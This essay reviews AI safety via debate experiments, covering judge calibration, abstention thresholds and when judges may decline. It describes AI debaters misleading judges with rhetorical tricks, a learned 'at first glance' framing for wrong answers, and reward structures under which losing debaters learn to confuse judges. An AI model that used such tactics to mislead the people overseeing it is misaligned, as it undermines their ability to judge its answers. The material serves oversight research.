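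Michael (2024), lead author of the 2023 debate experiment, described the goal in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* as a judge "calibrated enough to be able to avoid costly mistakes". Michael also raised a problem that calibration doesn't solve, which is how a judge should choose between two wrong answers so that training moves the model in the right direction. Researchers have barely explored this problem.

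### The hidden-story experiment

The 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues is still the most detailed source on how sure human judges are. Nineteen people took part, each as both debater and judge. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were on the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience in Jewish legal reasoning.

The questions were about science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted, at most 250 characters per turn. Judges had almost no other information, and in 91% of debates their opening credences were between 45% and 55%. The researchers paid judges by the hour whatever their score, ranked them on a leaderboard, and showed them the official answer after each debate so they could learn from their mistakes.

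Judges had no "I cannot tell" verdict. The closest option was to report 50/50, which scored −1 before any length penalty. A judge who thought one answer was 60% likely could expect −0.97 for reporting 60%, so the scoring always favored reporting even a slight preference over 50/50. The experiment therefore measured how much doubt judges had and left the overseer to decide how much was too much.

The researchers had human judges assess debates and assigned consultancies, and compared human debaters and consultants with GPT-4 in the same roles. To measure calibration, they grouped final verdicts into 10-point confidence bands and compared the confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts. An error of 0.11 means confidence and accuracy differed by 11 points on average.

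| Who argued | Sessions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average rounds | Average score | Score without length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | 2.7 | −0.89 | −0.76 |
| One person | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | 4.0 | −1.24 | −1.04 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | 3.8 | −1.20 | −1.01 |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | 4.2 | −1.16 | −0.95 |

The last column adds back 0.05 for every round. If the first round was free, each figure in it should be 0.05 lower.

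Debate between people did better than consultancy on every measure. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the researchers introduced consultancy only partway through. The two groups of sessions therefore also differed in other ways. Judges varied a lot, and the best two got all 36 of their human debates right.

Only the debates between people scored better than −1, the score for reporting 50/50 at the start and ending the session immediately. The length penalty explains most of the shortfall in the other three rows. But even without it, judges who were right 74% to 80% of the time scored about the same as someone who always reported 50/50, because the logarithmic score falls so sharply for confident mistakes. For instance, giving the correct answer a 1% chance scores −6.6.

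If judges had reported exactly 74% for their preferred answer in every human consultancy, they would have averaged −0.83 instead of −1.04. In the human debates, reporting 84% every time would have averaged −0.63 instead of −0.76. The judges couldn't have known these percentages in advance, but a judge whose confidence rises and falls with the evidence should still score better than one who always reports the same number.

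In debates between people, judges were too cautious when they reported less than 90% confidence and too sure when they reported more. Verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. If c is 0.1, deciding 100 such debates gives an average loss of 12, while abstaining on all of them gives a loss of 10. An overseer who took the judges' 95% at face value would therefore have wrongly chosen to decide. The margin is small, and with only 154 debates in total, the true accuracy could well be above 90%, which would make deciding better. Abstaining would be clearly better at c = 0.05 and clearly worse at c = 0.2.

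Judges' doubts were less well placed in consultancy. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching the model in a clumsy lie gave judges firm evidence, while an honest consultant had no comparable way to prove its honesty. A judge who rejected every answer from a consultant that seemed untrustworthy would therefore have rejected many correct ones.

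The debates between copies of GPT-4 are the best example of well-placed doubt. GPT-4 quoted much less useful evidence than people did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. Judges learned little from these debates and often reflected that in their credences, many of which were between 50% and 60%. These debates had the lowest calibration error of the four settings when judges' reports at every turn are counted, not just their final ones.

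### Which mistakes could abstention have prevented?

Michael and colleagues read every human debate in which the judge chose the wrong answer and tagged each one with one or more causes of the mistake. The percentages they report are consistent with a total of 24 mistakes.

Three of them involved a bad question, which either assumed something false or had a plainly wrong official answer. The researchers asked judges to find the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, so a judge who noticed the flaw still did best by guessing what the author had in mind. A both-wrong verdict would have helped in these cases only if the researchers had also counted it as correct.

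In six of the 24, the judge stopped after a single round, and in two, immediately after switching sides. Abstention would have prevented these mistakes only if the judge was in doubt when stopping, since a judge who thinks the matter is settled won't abstain. But a judge in doubt usually had good reason to continue. At 80% confidence, a judge expects a score of −0.72 and could gain up to 0.72 from further rounds, each of which carries a penalty of 0.05. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind. That seems better than abstention, because in these debates one side hadn't yet had the chance to answer the argument that persuaded the judge.

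Abstaining would make sense for a few of the other mistakes. One debate was hard to follow even for an attentive judge. Two depended on fine differences in meaning, and in another the right answer required large guesses beyond the text. Including the three bad questions, there are at most seven mistakes out of 24 in which a careful judge might have felt that something was wrong with the choice itself.

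The more common causes are less promising. In nine debates the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in seven the dishonest side played on a mistaken intuition. Judges usually don't know when they have missed an argument. The researchers hoped that recording doubt would let debate "fail gracefully" when the arguments became too complex to judge. But they add that this requires calibrated judges, and that calibration remained difficult for the most confident verdicts.

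### A threshold applied afterwards

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar hidden stories, with language models as the debaters. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21, selected for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. Judges couldn't decline to answer, and they had to report a confidence between 5% and 95%. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. Judges who only read a finished debate did as well as those who could ask the debaters questions.

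The researchers then tested what would happen if an overseer ignored hesitant verdicts. In the debates that judges only read, dropping every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the dropped verdicts were right about 77% of the time. The table shows what is lost per 100 questions.

| Policy | Wrong verdicts | Abstentions | Cost if c = 0.1 | Cost if c = 0.25 |
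|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide everything | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Abstain below 75% | 4 | 35 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 100 | 10 | 25 |

The threshold removes eight of the 12 mistakes but also gives up 27 correct verdicts. That is worthwhile if the penalty for abstaining is small. Under Chow's rule, judges should abstain below 75% confidence when c = 0.25, but deciding every case gives a slightly lower total penalty because these judges were right more often than they thought. The most confident judges in the 2023 experiment, by contrast, were overconfident.

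Several differences could explain this. Khan and colleagues chose their judges more selectively and used models instead of trained student debaters, and a scale that ends at 95% can't record stronger beliefs. Michael described the 2024 judges as reasonably calibrated, or at least not overconfident.

These figures are the best evidence so far that human judges of a debate can doubt the right cases. But Khan and colleagues chose the threshold after the judges had finished. The judges also had to answer every time, and might have read less carefully if they could have passed on the hard cases. The debaters were trying to win a verdict, so they had no reason to confuse the judge. Losing debaters would have a reason if a rejection gave them half the reward.

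### When research removes doubt

In a game with a proposer and a critic, unlike in most debates, the judge knows which answer the AI would give if nobody had assigned it a side, and may already trust the proposer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on three questions out of four. Participants couldn't decline to answer, but they reported probabilities, so they could choose 50%.

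In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability, talked to a language model, and then gave another probability. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a very short debate. After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time overall. They would have done better by always adopting the model's answers, which were right 75% of the time.

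Reading both arguments made people more sceptical. A person starting at 50% confidence in the model's answer would on average have moved to 74% after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. The group that read both was more accurate on questions the model got wrong. But it wasn't significantly more accurate overall, and its probabilities were worse by the Brier score, the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the truth. The researchers' explanation is that the model answered three questions in four correctly, so extra doubt usually made people's judgements worse.

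In the second study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability at the start, another after reading GPT-4's answer, and a final one after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4, but it didn't help. The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time.

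Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong and the research should have exposed the mistake, including in the group that earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants trusted GPT-4 more whenever they found support for any of its claims. A separate group of only ten people, who did the research without seeing an AI's answer, was right 73% of the time, and two of them beat all 106 of the others.

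In a setting like this, judges who could abstain would do so less often after researching the question, even on questions where the AI had misled them. So requiring more work before a verdict doesn't guarantee that judges' remaining doubt will fall on the verdicts most likely to be wrong. But nobody argued the other side during that research, so the result may not apply to further rounds of debate.

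### People and models judging the same claims

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues compared human judges with language models. It used claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules. (By contrast, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, partly to find judges with strong existing views.) In total, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment. Each person had to choose one of two statements and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy.

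| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41% | 58% | 58 | 68 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51% | 49% | 57 | 73 |

Debate made people more accurate and more confident, while consultancy made them even more confident but no more accurate. If these judges could have abstained when unsure, they would probably have abstained least often after consultancy, even though just over half of those verdicts were wrong.

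Doubt was also misplaced among the people who read debates. Carro and colleagues asked everyone beforehand about the general topic, for instance whether mirror-image molecules exist. Of those who started with the correct general belief, 70% chose the right statement after the debate, with an average confidence of 66. Those who started with the wrong belief were slightly more confident, averaging 70, though only 44% of them chose the right statement. This second group had also learned more, since only 20% had chosen the right statement before the debate.

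People were still somewhat more likely to be right when they were more confident. The researchers pooled people who had read a debate, including some who would go on to discuss it in groups, and tried several confidence thresholds. Overall, 61% of verdicts were right. That rose to 74% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and to 75% at the highest threshold, 85. Only 28% of verdicts reached 85, and by subtraction the rest were right about 56% of the time.

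These ratings aren't credences, because 0 meant "not at all confident" and someone who was guessing might reasonably have put 0 or 50. An overseer can still apply Chow's rule to the accuracy figures. If c is between 0.25 and 0.44, accepting only verdicts rated 85 or above beats both deciding everything and abstaining on everything. Below that range, even the most confident verdicts weren't accurate enough to adopt, and above it, the hesitant ones were accurate enough too.

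The researchers also sorted judges into 72 groups of three and gave confident votes more weight, which didn't require anyone to abstain. This produced the right answer in 47 groups, compared with 45 under an ordinary majority vote. A difference of two groups is very little evidence, but the method does let an unsure judge contribute something. Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room was less useful, as their accuracy stayed at about 62% while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

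The models began with much more knowledge, and debate had mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which wasn't quite statistically significant, and Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The models probably knew most of the facts already, so the debate gave them less new information and could still mislead them.

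People also corrected false starting beliefs more readily than Claude Sonnet 4 did. When the researchers instructed Claude to hold the wrong general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%, while people who already held such beliefs improved from 20% to 44%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they told Claude to answer from its assigned point of view and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Claude's reported confidence fell in every version, even where its accuracy rose, so a threshold that suits people can't simply be reused for a model.

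### Tricks that judges don't notice

Judges can doubt an argument only if something about it strikes them as suspicious. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and said which of two suspects was guilty. One of the two was always guilty, and judges had to choose between them. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches with a single rhetorical trick: repeating an early framing of the case, slipping in a logical fallacy, using needless jargon, or talking at greater length. They applied each trick to the side accusing the real culprit in some debates and to the other side in others.

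On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The four individual estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant by itself. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none in the other. The effect in an ordinary debate could therefore be smaller, although a debater trained against human judges might find better tricks.

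A bias like this undermines the case for ignoring abstention in low-stakes training. Errors that always favour jargon don't average out over thousands of debates, so training reinforces its use.

Asking judges to decline when they notice a trick would catch only some of these cases. The researchers asked about tricks only after the verdict, and about 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used one. These participants had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the trick may have protected them, or people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it manipulative.

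Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and the same side opened every debate about a given story, so part of this gap may exist because the two stories in which the correct side spoke first were easier.

An overseer could respond by showing the debate to two judges in opposite orders and abstaining if they disagree. This wouldn't require either judge to feel doubt. If we take the figures at face value and assume the two judges err independently, both would pick the true answer in 26% of cases and the false answer in 22%. The overseer would abstain on the other 52% and be right in only 54% of the cases it decided. Removing the effect of speaking order doesn't help much when judges have so little idea of the answer.

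Liu and colleagues also found that, among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. The study didn't assign people to either kind of reasoning, so those who focused on physical evidence may just have been better judges. But if the pattern holds up, an overseer could use a judge's stated reasons, rather than their confidence, to decide whether to accept a verdict.

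### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared judges who had to pick a side with judges who could decline to on the same debates, and it may be that no published debate experiment with human judges has. The closest substitutes are the 50/50 report in the 2023 experiment and the thresholds that researchers applied to finished verdicts in 2024 and 2026. These show how confidence relates to accuracy among people who had to reach a view, but not when people would choose to decline.

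Human judges might hardly ever decline to pick a side. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) used practices from wargame adjudication to improve evaluation and grading by AI judges. These included a "not sure" option, taken from a voting method for human participants in which the number of "not sure" votes indicates how important a result is. The AI judges never used the option in 1,511 rulings. People might behave differently, or might go to the other extreme and decline whenever a debate looked like hard work.

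A fair test would have to penalise abstentions. Suppose judges who must choose get 16 of 100 debates wrong, while judges who may decline pass on 20 and get 10 of the other 80 wrong. The second group is more accurate on the debates it decides, at 87.5% compared with 84%. If each error counts as 1 and each abstention as c, the second group's total penalty is 12 at c = 0.1 and 18 at c = 0.4, compared with 16 for the first group, so allowing abstention is better only at the lower value of c. The test would also need some debates in which both answers are wrong, to find out whether people recognise them.

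## Model judges: what happens when they may decline

Comparing judges who must decide with judges who may decline is much easier when the judges are language models, because researchers can show the same debate to the same judge under several sets of rules. Most experiments with model judges have used only one set of rules, though. Some judges had to pick one of two answers, while others could ask for another round, call a tie, or reject the only answer on offer.

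### Two answers and no way to decline

The training runs in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* used fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, which are now outdated. But the team trained the judge as well as the debater, which later experiments have seldom done. The debater read a story the judge couldn't see and wrote a separate argument for each of two answers. A language model chooses its next word by giving every candidate a raw score, called a logit. The debater's reward for an argument was the judge's logit for that answer minus its logit for the other.

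The two debaters' rewards add up to zero. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so a debater's reward is 0 when the judge is at 50/50, 2.2 when the judge gives its side 90%, and 4.6 at 99%. A losing debater therefore gains by leaving the judge undecided, as it would if a rejection gave a reward of one half. Moving a judge from 90% to 99% also raises the reward slightly more than moving an undecided judge to 90%. Training therefore rewards debaters for removing the judge's doubt whether or not they are right, which is unhelpful if the overseer later wants to treat that doubt as a reason to abstain.

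The team trained the judge to predict the correct answers. On 500 questions held back from training, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and to 77.7% after 50. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%, even with training. Each version of the main judge faced the same range of debaters, so the gain came from training the judge, not from better arguments. Accuracy was much lower when one side was more skilled than the other, but raising the skill of both sides equally had no strong effect.

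In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the team left out abstention, mainly for simplicity. According to the paper, this was the first time that training debaters had significantly improved judges' accuracy. Before the team began training the judge, the debater had learned to open its case for a wrong answer by remarking that the right one might seem correct "at first glance". Training the judge alongside the debater solved this problem.

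Kenton and colleagues tested four judge models on nine tasks in 2024, again with a forced choice. They also measured how often each judge was right without a debate. The judge's own answer is an obvious fallback when a debate goes undecided. When the debaters could quote an article hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was right more often with debate than without it. On tasks where nothing was hidden, such as mathematics and logic, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 (the same model as the debaters) less accurate. Using the judge's own answer therefore loses little accuracy on tasks like these.

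In the open versions of these protocols, one model argued for the answer it believed. That answer was right 88% of the time on tasks with a hidden article, 84% on text tasks without one, and 71% on questions with images. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the model had chosen rightly or wrongly, so the judge's agreement gives the overseer no further evidence that the answer is right. If the model is right 84% of the time, the answers that the judge accepts will also be right 84% of the time.

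In open debate, where a second model argued against the first one's choice, the judge was much better at noticing wrong choices but also somewhat more likely to reject right ones. Forcing the judge to choose can therefore give worse results than having no judge. Suppose the first model is right 84% of the time and, using invented rates, the judge sides with it in 75% of debates when it is right and in 45% when it is wrong.

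| What the overseer adopts | Questions decided | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| The first model's answer, every time | 100% | 84% |
| The judge's choice, every time | 100% | 72% |
| The first model's answer, only if the judge agrees | 70% | 90% |

When this judge sides with the second model, it is right only 30% of the time, because the first model was already very likely to be right. The judge's disagreement is therefore a good reason to check the first model's answer, but not to switch to the second's. Under Chow's rule, abstaining on those questions is better than always trusting the first model if the penalty for an abstention, c, is below about 0.3.

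### Judges who can ask for another round

A judge that may delay its vote can respond to doubt by asking for more evidence. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 play both debaters and the judge on 100 of the easier questions about hidden texts. After each round, the judge either continued the debate or voted, and in either case it gave a probability for each answer. It had to vote in the fifth round, and it was told to finish in as few rounds as possible without losing much accuracy.

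The judge nearly always continued until it was forced to stop. In the basic version, its probabilities often stayed close to 50/50. One of the published debates shows why waiting didn't help much. The question was why a magazine article mentions so many prices. One answer was that the prices show how careless New York's elite is with money, and the other that they show how generously it spends large sums. Both sides kept quoting the same passage about expense-account lunches. The judge's probability for the first answer rose from 50% to 60% to 70%, stayed there for a round, and fell back to 60% at the vote. A judge that could give its own answer might have said that the two options hardly differ.

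The researchers recorded a debate as "no answer" when the final probabilities were exactly 50/50 or when their software couldn't read them. The judge couldn't choose this as a verdict. The researchers then made the debaters' wording more random and added noise to the probabilities that the debaters saw. With both changes, the judge was right more often (p = 0.045) and fewer debates ended with no answer (p = 0.035), although these are one-tailed tests on only 100 questions. This may be because the varied wording made the debaters repeat themselves less. If so, the share of undecided debates depended on how the debaters wrote as well as how hard the questions were.

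Human judges in the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues lost points for each extra round. GPT-3.5 was told to be quick but faced no penalty for ignoring the instruction. A designer who lets a model judge delay will probably need to penalize each round, or the judge may routinely use the maximum number allowed.

### Judges who can call a tie

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, drew on ten datasets to collect about 900 questions on which people disagree, each with two defensible answers. Where they knew how people had voted, they generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% gave the same answer. Some questions are matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Others are unsolved ("Are there parallel universes?") or depend on moral or causal judgements. In one, a father stops to help an injured stranger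 and arrives late at his son's school, so a neighbour drives the boy home and a drunk driver hits their car. The question is whether the father caused his son's injury.

The researchers tested Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. Each model answered the questions, judged pairs of short arguments written by another copy of itself, and judged three-round debates between two copies. In an initial test, GPT-4o often picked a side if the instructions didn't mention a neutral answer, so the researchers offered one in every version of the experiment. That test covered only one model, so it is weak evidence for the general claim that models rarely stay neutral unless the instructions offer that option.

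An explicit option didn't make judges neutral either. The models were generally most neutral when they answered the questions themselves, and all five took sides much more often when they compared two arguments side by side. Debates also made them take sides more often on most kinds of question, although the Llama models became more neutral in one or two categories. The AI judges in *Thumb on the scale* went further and never used their "not sure" option. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that gives users balanced answers will also be balanced as a judge.

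A judge can treat a question as open and still rate one argument higher. The instructions for comparing arguments asked about qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth. The researchers read the judges' explanations and found that judges gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to which side an argument took, and that they often called a tie when both sides argued well. Such a tie is a verdict on the arguments, so it isn't an abstention.

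In another version, the judge scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as a tie. A pair of 9s therefore counted the same as a pair of 2s, although the 9s suggest that both sides have a good case and the 2s that neither does. When the researchers replaced the arguments with bare answers such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low scores, which counted as extreme neutrality. An overseer can tell these cases apart by keeping both scores, much as with Kosoy's separate probabilities, instead of recording only a tie.

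The rate of ties after a debate depended mostly on which model was judging and hardly changed when different models debated. If this also holds for factual questions, a judge's readiness to decline is largely a tendency of that model and only partly a response to what the debaters said. All the questions in this benchmark were chosen because people disagree about them, so it can't show whether judges that call more ties call them when they should.

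### Judges who can reject the only answer

Elasky and colleagues had a weaker model judge a stronger model's solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, both with and without a critic. In both versions, the model that wrote the solution also defended it.

The table separates the two kinds of error, as shares of all cases.

| Debater and judge | Wrong solution accepted: no critic | With critic | Correct solution rejected: no critic | With critic |
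|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 18.3% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 27.7% | 18.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | 16.0% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (programs) | 13.5% | 13.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programs) | 13.3% | 14.9% | 10.3% | 7.5% |

In the top three rows, the critic greatly reduced false acceptances without causing more false rejections. The Opus judge still accepted 47% of wrong solutions, down from 70% without a critic. In the bottom two rows, the critic made little difference.

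The researchers care most about false acceptances because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward. That difference holds if a rejection leaves the model unchanged. But many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and discourage those that score below average, so rejecting a correct solution teaches the model to avoid it.

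According to the paper, a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and if the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions failed in the bottom two rows. The researchers had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts for signs that the judge had done its own checking. In the gpt-oss pairing, Opus found them in 67% to 82% of the judge's correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program fails when the input is 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and accepted the solution with 99% confidence, so discarding hesitant verdicts would not have removed this error.

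A later account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), instead describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Five pairings are too few to settle which description is better, since the most capable models were also the ones that satisfied both of the paper's conditions.

### Doubt by default, and rejecting what both sides accept

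Under the instructions for the programming problems, the judge could call a solution incorrect only if it had a concrete input on which the program failed, and in doubtful cases it was to lean towards "correct". It also had to distrust the author's defence and work through an example itself. A judge following these rules accepts solutions it is unsure about, whereas the mathematics judge described earlier had to reject any solution that relied on an unproved advanced result.

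The researchers removed all four clauses for the larger Qwen pairing. They measured performance on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 without a critic, but only from 0.83 to 0.85 with one, so the critic's benefit fell from 14 points to 7. Few experiments have come this close to varying how a judge handles doubt, but because the researchers removed the clauses together, we can't tell how much the rule for doubtful cases mattered by itself.

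Telling a weak judge to reason for itself can also make it less accurate. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason before giving a verdict either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy. They suspected that weak judges then ignored better reasoning from the debaters. In an example from Elasky and colleagues, the judge rejected a correct solution even though both debaters had accurately described how it worked. The judge claimed that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, but the line just before prevented that.

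Judges who may reject an answer that both sides accept can catch mistakes that both sides missed, but they seldom seem to have done so. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic endorsed a wrong solution in 8.3%, 20.2% and 7.2% of cases, and the judge accepted one in 8.3%, 18.5% and 8.7%. These rates are so close that the judges were probably following the critic most of the time. After the critic's opening statement, the rest of the debate rarely changed the verdict, which stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases.

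### Accuracy against the share of cases decided

Rejecting a single solution doesn't supply another, so an overseer can treat "incorrect" as a decision to pass the case on. The same results then show how many cases each judge decides and how reliably. The table gives the approximate share of solutions each judge accepted, followed by the share of those accepted solutions that were wrong.

| Debater and judge | Solution alone | With its author's defence | With defence and critic |
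|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 65%, 21% wrong | 80%, 23% wrong | 71%, 12% wrong |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 55%, 29% wrong | 86%, 32% wrong | 78%, 24% wrong |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 86%, 20% wrong | 86%, 19% wrong | 79%, 11% wrong |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 77%, 17% wrong | 77%, 18% wrong | 78%, 17% wrong |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 63%, 18% wrong | 68%, 20% wrong | 73%, 21% wrong |

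On the puzzles, hearing only the author's defence made judges accept many more solutions, but the accepted ones were no more reliable. With a critic added, judges accepted somewhat fewer solutions and made far fewer errors. They still accepted more solutions than a judge who saw only the solution, and a smaller share of the accepted ones were wrong. A useful critic can therefore improve both accuracy and the share of cases decided, whereas a confidence threshold can only improve one by reducing the other.

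Someone also has to deal with the rejected cases. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it rejected 53 of 119, and 25 of those were correct. An expert reviewing all 53 would have spent almost half the time confirming correct work. With a critic, the judge rejected 26, and only one of those was correct.

Under Chow's rule, relying on a judge by adopting the solutions it accepts is better than passing everything on only if the share of them that are wrong is below c. At c = 0.1, where a check is a tenth as bad as a mistake, no entry in the table qualifies, although the larger Qwen pairing with a critic comes close at 11%. At c = 0.25, every pairing with a critic qualifies. Solutions that the judge accepts with high confidence may be wrong less often, so an overseer could try adopting only those. But the gpt-oss judge gave 99% to a faulty program, so high confidence is not enough to show that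 a solution is correct.

### Debaters who haven't learned the rule

None of the debaters in these tests with ties, delays or rejections had been trained under the rule being tested. Anthropic trained its debaters, but with a judge who had to choose. Guan and Hou trained both players in a game where the overseer can end up with no answer, but neither player learned much. No experiment described here trained the same debaters both with and without an option for the judge to reject both answers, and such an experiment may not exist yet. The closest evidence is the preliminary runs with draws in the August 2026 training study, but the researchers didn't explain how they rewarded a draw.

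Tests on fixed debaters can't fill this gap because fixed debaters don't respond to rewards. In the earlier example, a debater with a 20% chance of winning can confuse the judge into rejecting both sides half the time. If untrained models argue confusingly in 5% of such debates, the judge in a test will reject both sides in 2.5% of them, whatever reward the designers attach to a rejection.

The reward for a rejection would matter if the sides were trained. If each side gets 0.5 for a rejection, the losing side scores better by being confusing than by being clear, so it learns to always be confusing. If each side gets 0, the losing side learns to be clear.

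| Share of debates rejected | Rejection pays 0 | Rejection pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained debaters | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Best of 16 arguments | about 0% | 28% |
| Trained debaters | 0% | 50% |

The middle row shows an approximation that takes less compute. Before its training runs, the Anthropic team had the debater write several arguments and kept the one that most increased the judge's confidence in the debater's answer. Researchers could instead keep the argument with the highest expected reward when rejection is allowed. If 5% of arguments are confusing, a batch of 16 contains at least one confusing argument 56% of the time, so this method would reveal most of the problem without any training.

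This shortcut can't find tactics that the untrained model would almost never try but that training can build up gradually. It would also miss the shared silence that a low reward for rejection can encourage, because that silence requires each side to adapt to the other. The Anthropic team chose each argument against a dummy opponent that only stated an answer.

Training can greatly change how often critics object. Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics objected to a correct solution in fewer than 2% of puzzle cases and in 3% to 11% of programming cases, so an objection was strong evidence of a mistake. In the August 2026 study, the critic rarely conceded anything after training. A judge that had learned to reject whenever the critic objected would then reject nearly everything.

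The judge may therefore need retraining when the debaters change, as it did when Anthropic's debater learned its "at first glance" trick. Developers who know the correct answers could train a judge to abstain by penalising it 1 for a wrong verdict and c for an abstention. They would also need to include questions on which both answers are wrong, so that the judge learns to recognise them. While training the debaters, they could keep testing the judge on a fixed set of questions that it used to judge correctly. If it started abstaining on those, the debaters would probably have learned to confuse it.
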